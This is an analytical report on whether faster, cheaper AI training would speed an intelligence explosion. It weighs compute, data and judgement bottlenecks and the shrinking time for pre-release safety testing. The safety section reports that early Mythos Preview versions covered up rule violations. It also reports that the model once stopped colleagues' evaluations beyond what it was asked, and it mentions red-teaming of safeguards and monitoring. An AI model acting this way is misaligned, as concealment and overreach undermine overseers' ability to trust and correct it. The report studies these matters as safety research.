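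Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if the first AI to automate research takes three months to train. Finishing that quickly becomes much more plausible if training runs have shortened to a month or less by then. He called the analysis a rough research note and had limited confidence in its methods. The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of months, because replacing old training takes time.

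### Squeezing a run into less time

Both models assume that a laboratory can turn an efficiency gain into a shorter run. This is easiest if the new method needs fewer training steps. If it makes each step smaller instead, the same number of chips share less work per step and spend more of their time waiting for one another. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training can't run enough in parallel.

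Faster thinking doesn't remove this limit. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a thought experiment in which a company's AI researchers get 50 years of working time in a single year. If they wanted to spend five of those years on a training run with 50,000 H100 chips, the run would have to finish in a tenth of a calendar year. That would take 2.5 million chips and a training method that could use them all at once.

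The time RL needs for its attempts sets another minimum on the length of a training run. If RL takes 20 days of a 30-day run and only pretraining gets faster, the run can't fall below 20 days. The k in the formula should therefore describe the whole run, including RL, not just the stage that got faster.

### Improvement without a new base model

Some improvements don't have to wait for retraining. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways to run a finished model, and perhaps fine-tuning (a short period of extra training). A laboratory that halves the computing power needed to run its AI researchers can run twice as many the same day. For these improvements, the version of the spreadsheet without retraining is the better guide.

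RL falls between the two. It takes time and compute, but a lab can apply it to an existing base model. The gains from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, which Kaplan attributes to RL, came with almost no change in loss. A company could pretrain a new base model twice a year and still produce a clearly better model every two months by improving the RL.

Further post-training of an existing base model can shorten the time between generations even if pretraining takes as long as ever, so delaying pretraining alone won't reliably delay the next generation. But Davidson and Houlden think that returns to post-training on the same base model may diminish steeply. A laboratory would then need a new base model to keep up the pace, and the length of pretraining would matter again.

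### What the 2026 figures change

Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This counts against the simple model's assumption that runs get shorter as progress accelerates.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, which suggests that some training runs are now short. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a late-2025 cluster, with 200,000 H100s or a comparable number of other chips, could perform 1.3e27 operations in three months at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. At that speed, a run of 1e26 FLOP would take about a week.

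If Anthropic could take just a week to train an AI that automates research, Davidson's 100-day case would greatly overstate the delay, and even his 30-day case would probably overstate it.

If training runs were already short, shortening them further would also help less. If training took one week of a 60-day interval between generations, p would be about 12%, and even instant training would speed up the cycle only 1.13 times, because the other 53 days would remain.

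But we can't tell how long a run took from its FLOP total. Anthropic may have used a small part of its cluster for each run, and RL can take weeks without using many operations. The largest models may also be exceptions. The same commenter guesses that Mythos and OpenAI's Spud each took about 1e27 FLOP, which would take about ten weeks on that cluster. If the first AI to automate research comes from a run like those, the 100-day case is still relevant. To choose between Davidson's cases, an outsider would need to know how many days Anthropic's strongest models spent in pretraining and in RL.

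### How long a laboratory should train

A developer chooses the length of a training run as well as its size. A longer run does more computation on the same chips, but it has to start earlier to finish by the same date, so it begins with older methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out when the extra computation stops making up for the older methods.

Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts a little later, the run loses some training time but gains from better chips and methods. When hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, a delay of one day improves them by a fraction g/365. It also costs the run one day out of its length. The two effects balance when the length of the run, in years, is

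$$L = \frac{1}{g}$$

Epoch AI later estimated that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing speed a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so runs longer than 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months, aren't worthwhile. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the limit falls to 5.7 months. At the monthly doubling in Davidson's spreadsheet, it falls to about six weeks. A laboratory that expected such rapid progress would have good reason to abandon 100-day runs before it began, which favours Davidson's simple model unless automation came as a surprise.

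Stopping well short of the limit sacrifices only a modest amount of capability. At Epoch AI's growth rates, a three-month run provides about two thirds as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run that finishes on the same day. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the difference is about 0.07 points, an eighth of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A developer might well accept that loss to have its chips free for most of the year.

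Training runs can usefully last longer if the developer can upgrade partway through. Sevilla and colleagues get a limit of 6.5 months when they count growing budgets, along with better hardware and methods, as reasons to wait before starting. If a company can add newly bought chips midway, it no longer has to wait for the larger budget, and the limit rises to 10.2 months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* adds that developers regularly save a model during training and can resume with an improved learning method, so some gains from later research can reach a run that has already started. Renting chips favors shorter runs, since a developer can wait until shortly before its deadline and then train briefly on many more chips.

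But developers don't seem to choose run lengths by this rule. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post based on research from 2023, compares the theory with 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which is compatible with most of the theoretical limits. But the average run used chips released two and a half years earlier, so developers were evidently not timing their runs to get the newest hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, said hardware and software progress was too unpredictable to plan around.

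In an update to the same post, Epoch AI defends the limit as a rough maximum but agrees that other factors usually determine how long a run lasts. Developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing the model late. Stronger competition can therefore shorten runs even if training doesn't get cheaper.

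## Checking what else limits progress

Cheaper training speeds up AI progress only if the cost of training was limiting it. A laboratory might cut the cost of a final training run and still lack chips for experiments, data worth training on, or people who know what to try next. The saving is also small if only the final run gets cheaper. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, so cutting their cost to a quarter would have freed about 7% of that budget.

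Each possible limit has its own test. Most of the tests involve adding more of one thing and changing nothing else.

| Possible limit | Test |
|---|---|
| Research compute | Give some teams, picked at random, twice the chips. Do they find many more improvements? |
| Data and RL environments | Spend the next million dollars on new tasks instead of more training on the old ones. Does the model improve more? |
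| Chips and power | Offer to pay more. Do more chips arrive this quarter? |
| Time to run and score tasks | Add chips to a training run. Does it finish sooner? |
| Human judgement | Let AI agents choose half of the experiments. Do those succeed as often as the rest? |
| Capacity to serve models | Wait for a surge in customer demand. Do research teams lose chips? |

### The ceiling that research compute sets

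The best-studied candidate is research compute. Suppose AI systems could supply almost unlimited research labour while the number of chips stayed the same. Researchers would have far more ideas, but they would still need chips to find out which ones work. Economists describe how two such inputs combine with a formula called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

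Here Y is the pace of progress in methods and data, K is research compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The share a measures how much compute matters at today's mix, where 1% more compute raises Y by about a%. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, each doubling of labour speeds up progress by the same factor, however much labour there already is. Below 0, a fixed amount of either input limits how much the other can speed up progress.

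Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without end. When ρ is negative, L to the power ρ shrinks towards zero and the second term vanishes, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = a^{1/\rho}$$

No amount of research labour can push progress past that multiple of its present speed.

| ρ | Ceiling if a = 0.5 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | 1.5x |
| −0.5 | 4x | 2.3x |
| −0.4 | 6x | 2.8x |
| −0.2 | 32x | 7.6x |
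| −0.1 | 1,024x | 58x |
| 0 | none | none |

Tom Davidson uses a = 0.5 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and treats a as less important than ρ. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI labs spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute. In a company that spends efficiently, that share equals a. At ρ = −0.2, raising a from 0.5 to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32x to less than 8x.

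### Davidson's replies

Epoch AI had raised the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Other economic estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson gives several reasons why AI research should be less constrained than manufacturing.

The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could multiply labour by many thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. If they are right, a ceiling of 6x is too low, since better researchers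 alone would reach it.

Davidson also finds the ceilings themselves implausible. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and tune every piece of software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent to running a smaller experiment. In the long run, companies also reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and very fast AI workers might do that in weeks. Progress can also continue if just one route to better AI avoids the compute limit.

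These replies show convincingly that factories are a poor guide, but they offer no measurement to replace them. Davidson's own range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, comes largely from a judgement about how fast research could possibly go, which is itself in dispute. At those values the limit matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

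Compute can hold back an acceleration even when there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0 and a = 2/3, doubling research labour has only a third of the effect of doubling both inputs. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r, the returns to research effort, by three. This puts all of them below 1, the threshold above which progress can keep accelerating on software alone. One of the estimates, based on OpenAI's staff and spending, assumes that training efficiency improves threefold a year. Ho's later best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold would raise that estimate of r to about 2, or about 0.7 after dividing by three, which is still below the threshold.

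### Estimates from laboratories' own choices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and labour replace each other in AI research. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have used far more compute per employee as a result, whereas the ratio should have changed much less if each needs the other.

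They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress if σ is below 1, which makes the two complements, but not if σ is above 1, which makes them substitutes. At σ = 0, extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

The first specification uses the raw quantity of research compute. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which are comparable in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. It counts these because a test on a tiny model may not show what works in a huge one.

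| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same data imply that compute limits research either hardly at all or completely.

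Whitfill and Wu describe the robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but in the last row even the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, the value that separates the two conclusions.

The second column has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input under study, therefore never changes in these data. The regression models research compute per employee while controlling for training compute, so the estimate depends on how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute. Epoch AI's finding that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending in 2024 also suggests a very different ratio. A constant error in the ratio would not change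 σ, but drift in the true ratio over the decade would.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), written by nine economists and AI researchers including Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. That seems right. The study is more useful for showing that the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

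### When cheaper runs relax the limit

Researchers need experiments, and compute is only what they pay for them with. If better methods make every experiment four times cheaper, a laboratory with the same chips can run four times as many, which is the same as raising K from 1 to 4. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that efficiency gains have historically made both experiments and training runs cheaper in this way. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the formula gives these speeds:

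| Research labour | Experiments at today's cost | Experiments four times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1x | 1.9x |
| 100 times today's | 6x | 15.5x |
| Unlimited | 32x | 128x |

Cheaper experiments almost double the pace of progress with today's researchers, and multiply it by 2.6 with a hundred times the labour. Cheap training therefore becomes more valuable as AI systems take over more of the research, because experiments are then the scarcer input.

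The benefit disappears if the laboratory uses the saved compute to train a bigger model and needs experiments of matching size. Suppose it has 9e26 FLOP for research and plans a final training run of 1e26 FLOP. It can do nine full-size experiments. After a fourfold efficiency gain, it could train the same model with 2.5e25 FLOP and do 36. If it instead keeps the run at 1e26 to get a stronger model, it can still do only nine. If it enlarges the run to 4e26, it can do only two. Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote that better methods generally raise the effective size of the research budget and of the final run equally, so the ratio between them stays the same.

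Anthropic may have been on the favourable side of this in 2026, when most of its runs stayed below 1e26 FLOP. If its January run uses 1.5e27 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, a full-size experiment will use 15 times as much compute as one at 1e26.

Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments near the frontier. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. Yet progress in methods did not slow. This is good evidence that σ is not zero, because if it were, having fewer such experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many people laboratories hired. Researchers evidently learned from smaller experiments instead, though they may not be able to keep doing so.

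Some of the most valuable ideas may be hard to develop without a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in his sample had needed very little. Both findings can be true if many of the innovations that needed little compute were small improvements.

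Methods that help more as training runs grow, such as the Transformer, cause a similar difficulty for a laboratory whose training budget stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found these methods because they were planning large runs. Laboratories that expected to stay at a fixed size would look for methods that make better use of small runs, which might avoid the difficulty.

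### Data and RL environments

Better data is one of the main reasons training has become cheaper, so a shortage of good data could slow both the fall in costs and the growth in capabilities. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But this method requires a better model to learn from, and no such model exists at the frontier.

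Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will slow an acceleration but not stop it. Its first reasons are that more efficient methods need less data as well as less compute, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. The paper identifies two other likely sources of trouble.

The first limit is the quality of training data. AI labs now pay experts to demonstrate their work, or build RL environments (simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring) from software that people wrote. Both methods rely on skills people already have. Once AI is better than the best experts at a job, it will have to create better examples than any person could provide. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it takes more thought and compute.

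The second is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. AI systems understand the Transformer well partly because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. A method an AI invents next year will have no such literature. A person could learn it from one good paper, but today's models need far more examples than people do. The AI that invented the method might therefore be worse at using it than at using the one it replaces.

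Forethought argues that neither problem prevents acceleration, because each slows every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If missing data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. If the data problem instead made the second step twice as long and the third four times as long, all three would take 12 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody can yet measure it, because no AI has had to learn mainly from discoveries made by other AIs.

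Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, makes the opposing case in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He focuses on an earlier stage, arguing that AI systems will need new data just to master AI research. Much of what researchers know about designing experiments, running huge clusters or coordinating dozens of projects has never been written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, a laboratory would need months of recordings, its first attempt would fail, and learning to use the data would take longer still. Such small delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

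Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for frontier developers, reports a shortage of people. To teach models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs red teamers, who are experts at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. McIntyre also warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly to other tasks. It is confident mostly about what happens after that automation. Both sides therefore consider data a plausible limit for the next few generations. Cheaper training eases part of that limit, because a laboratory can generate more synthetic data and test more mixtures, but it doesn't increase the supply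 of red teamers.

Laboratories' spending on data shows how seriously they take the problem. Transformer estimates that they spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. By some guesses, they also use about 20% of their compute to produce data internally.

### Chips, power and paying customers

A single laboratory's research compute depends on its budget, but the industry's total depends on how many chips manufacturers can make and how many data centres can get power. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in AI computing capacity of about 3.3-fold a year, while the computation used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, but cheaper training delays the point at which their growth has to slow.

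In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) consider what would happen if compute grew more slowly before 2030. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so it would grow more slowly too. But the model assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress and rules out an acceleration from software alone, so we can't use it to test whether such an acceleration is possible.

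Evidence of physical limits is still mostly indirect. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Capacity could still grow quickly if companies build elsewhere. Chips also limit some developers far more than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with so little compute have the most to gain from cheap training.

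Customers and researchers compete for chips. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open Tülu 3 models, gives an example in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*: Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. He suggests watching how laboratories divide their compute. If extra research produced very rapid progress, they would put research ahead of serving customers. A falling research share would suggest that they don't expect extra research to speed up progress that much.

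That sign is hard to interpret on its own. A company may serve more customers to pay for research, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) treats the second quarter of 2026 as a time of shortage, when every use of chips left fewer for other uses. Running models has also become part of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If cheaper training frees up chips, a laboratory may give them to those agents before it gives them to anyone planning an experiment.

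### Waiting for results

Some steps take time no matter how many chips a laboratory has. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. The usual economic models leave this out, so their estimates of how fast automated research would go can be much too high.

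RL on long tasks makes the problem worse. Suppose a model needs eight hours to attempt a task, and training takes 100 rounds, each with fresh attempts by the latest version. The attempts alone take 800 hours, or 33 days. Twice as many chips would allow more attempts in each round, but the rounds would be just as long. Overlapping the rounds would save time, though the model would then learn partly from attempts by older versions of itself. A cheaper training method shortens this kind of training only if it needs fewer rounds or makes the model work faster.

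Scoring a result can take far longer outside software. Transformer gives the example of a drug against ageing, which might need a 60-year trial. AI research mostly avoids such delays, which is one reason it could accelerate well before medicine does.

### Judgement about what to try

Faster experiments put more pressure on the people who choose them, and AI systems are starting to help make those choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by its staff and by Claude. Models from 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

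Choosing well between options is easier than continuing to find good ones. METR tested this with agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model from the speedrun competition. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. Human contributors were expensive, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who soon strip the low branches. With more chips, such agents would search faster but run out of easy improvements sooner.

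In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that lasting friction in models' self-improvement will make progress look more like a straight line than an explosion. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance.

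Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem, since copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some researchers gain from directing 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Office politics also limits progress, because people still decide which teams get chips, and no company is likely to hand billions of dollars of equipment to agents working alone. Cheap experiments should ease the political problem, because a team that needs a tenth of the chips needs less permission to use them.

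Lambert's earlier essay criticised the scenario *AI 2027*. A reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replied that the scenario already allows for messy research. *AI 2027* assumes that AI able to do all the coding would speed up research only about fivefold. It also assumes that getting from there to AI that can do everything researchers do, including the parts that depend on judgement, would take humans about five years without AI help. The largest speed-ups come only after that. The weaknesses of current agents can therefore refute the forecast only if they persist.

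METR later found that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This result falls between the positions above, since it is a clear break from a straight line but well short of a fivefold speedup.

### What one more dollar or week would buy

A laboratory's managers are best placed to say what most limits its progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If extra compute helps far more than extra researchers, experiments are scarce and cheaper runs should speed up the work. If extra researchers help more, the laboratory already has results that nobody has time to use.

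Managers' answers to questions about doubling won't show where the ceiling is, though. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 1.41 times if ρ is 0, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.37 times if it is −0.5, and no manager could tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, the speedups are 10x, 6x and 3.3x. Managers would find these much harder to estimate, but a laboratory can begin to measure the effect by giving some teams far more AI labour and leaving their chips unchanged.

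Another check covers all the limits at once. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9% per point when spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is probably too high. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that training efficiency improves threefold a year. At Ho's tenfold rate, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The trend in the gain per point may be more informative than its level, because the gain should shrink if any limit tightens, even as models improve.

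Spending is a rougher guide to what limits progress. A sensible company divides its budget so that an extra dollar would help equally wherever it was spent. The large share that goes to compute therefore suggests that managers still expect more experiments to be useful. But this reasoning covers only what a laboratory can buy, and no laboratory can buy the result of an eight-hour task in one hour or hire another hundred expert red teamers within a week.

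To check for those limits, it helps to consider what researchers would do with an extra week before the next model is due. Shorter training runs will bring the next model sooner if researchers would spend that week waiting for runs to finish, but will mostly add to the work waiting for them if they would spend it writing new tasks, reading results or arguing about what to try.

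## Working out how much time safety work has

When training takes less time, the next model arrives sooner, but most of the work of checking the current one takes as long as before. Some of that work can easily be split among more people or chips, but the rest has to happen in order, because nobody can repair a fault before a test has found it. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order is called the critical path, and its length is the minimum time a laboratory needs to check and repair one model before the next arrives.

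### The tasks and how long they take

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic saw early signs of unusual ability during training and held the model back from most internal use for 24 hours, according to the system card, the document in which the company reports its tests. Staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel during that day. Employees got wide access on 24 February 2026, and a small group of partners received the model in April for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. General release came 105 days after wide internal use began, though Fable 5 was not the version that employees had started with.

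Figures for other models are scattered. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects what companies or testers have disclosed about how long outside testers had access to models. In the table below, dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do, such as helping someone make a weapon, and alignment audits look for harmful things it does without being asked.

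| Task | Main limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Computation, and people to read the results | Two weeks for METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Alignment audit | Elapsed time, because some faults appear only in long use | 24 hours for the first check of Mythos Preview, many hundreds of expert hours for the full assessment |
| Outside testing | The access that the developer grants | Three working days to four weeks in the recent cases that miclchen lists |
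| Building and hardening safeguards | Skilled people | "Multiple weeks" of hardening for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about two months between the limited and general releases of Mythos-class models |
| Checking internal monitoring | Skilled people | Three weeks for one researcher from METR to attack part of Anthropic's system |
| Fixing faults and retesting | Training time and human judgement | Several changes to Mythos Preview's training in about six weeks |
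| Learning from incidents | Elapsed time, because incidents have to happen first | A few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview before its limited release |

People can divide most of the work on safeguards among themselves. Before Fable 5 came out, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Quartz (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on any subject. A hundred people can do 4,000 hours of this red-teaming in a week.

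Rare faults are harder to hurry. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of sessions, testers need about 3/p sessions. Early versions of Mythos Preview clearly covered up a rule violation in fewer than one in a million of the coding transcripts that Anthropic monitored, so testers would need at least about three million transcripts to have that chance of seeing a case. Anthropic's automated audit has 2,300 sessions. It is designed to provoke bad behaviour, which improves the odds of finding it, but it is poor at imitating the very long sessions on networked computers in which the serious incidents occurred. In one of these incidents, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped all the similar evaluations that colleagues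 were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. The 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only once employees were using the model.

### A critical path of 95 days

Suppose a laboratory needs 45 days to test a finished model, 30 to repair the faults and 20 to retest it, for a total of 95 days. These figures are illustrative, since no developer has published its own. If a new model arrives every 180 days, the laboratory finishes with 85 days to spare. If one arrives every 60 days, the repairs are only half done when the next model is ready.

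The laboratory can then cut tests, let the models overlap or delay the release. If it cut only the first round of tests, that round would have to shrink from 45 days to 10 for everything to fit into 60 days. The laboratory would probably drop the long tests first, although they are the ones that catch rare faults.

Overlapping the work on successive models keeps all the tests but needs more staff. With 95 days of work per model and a new model every 60 days, an average of 1.6 models are in the process at any time. The second model also probably has some of the first model's faults, because repairs to the first end on day 75, 15 days after the second has finished training. Laboratories already keep several versions in use at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that when the company updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, the July versions stayed in its coding product, Codex.

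Delaying releases preserves the tests and the order of the steps, but releases then come every 95 days. The company has to accept that its rivals may launch first, and the delay doesn't stop its own staff from using the finished model.

The 95-day total also depends on the first repair working. If one in three repairs fails its retest, the laboratory needs an average of 1.5 rounds of repair and retesting, and the expected total rises to 120 days.

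Testing unfinished versions during training can shorten the process that follows it. If 30 of the 45 days of testing happen before training ends, the remaining work takes 65 days. Anthropic tests snapshots of its models throughout training, but results from an early snapshot may not hold for the final model. A small update may also need much less than the full process. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because developer assurances and other benchmarks agreed with its own tests.

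Anthropic's last four release intervals of 2025 averaged 68 days, and its three unreleased models of late 2026 came about six weeks apart. At either pace, a laboratory that needed 95 days for every model would always be behind.

### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tools and tests on near-final models.

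Software can now run in hours many tests that people once did by hand, so a shorter testing period doesn't have to mean fewer tests. But a person who knew about the GPT-4 tests said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, according to Windows Central. An automated suite would find such a capability in days only if somebody had already thought to test for it.

Some testers had more time than others. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that o3's testers had only days, but METR worked on o3 for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean to suggest that it had less time for o3 than for the earlier o1.

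The periods that miclchen collected show no steady decline since 2024.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Up to a week |
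| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, for biology | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew through most of 2025, after a large fall between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that outside evaluators got much more access than usual for GPT-5, which made the evaluation more meaningful. miclchen compiled the list with Claude and spot-checked it. It covers only disclosed periods, so it may not be typical of the industry.

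Most of the periods are short by the European Union's standard, though. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close, because METR received its first version four weeks before release.

Testers may also be able to use only part of the time they are given. METR got an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second version on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. It had to collect nearly all the results for the final model after the warning, in the last few days of a two-week evaluation.

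Some tests don't happen at all. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release that September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An incident can also reduce the time for testing. Anthropic had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after one while it tightened its controls.

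In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said that by July 2026 they had days for testing where they used to have weeks. They also described limits that more time would only partly relieve. Larger tests need more computation, and several testers often have to share one connection to a model, with a cap on use. EquiStamp, a testing company, wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would have had to bid against governments.

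Reviews of a developer's conclusions take even longer. In May 2026, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report lacked adequate evidence for its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automated research, but accepted the conclusion because of later evidence. By then Anthropic had given partners the much stronger Mythos Preview. Readers also have trouble keeping up. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz admits to skipping parts of the 319-page system card after working through similar documents for three other recent models.

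### When models suspect a test

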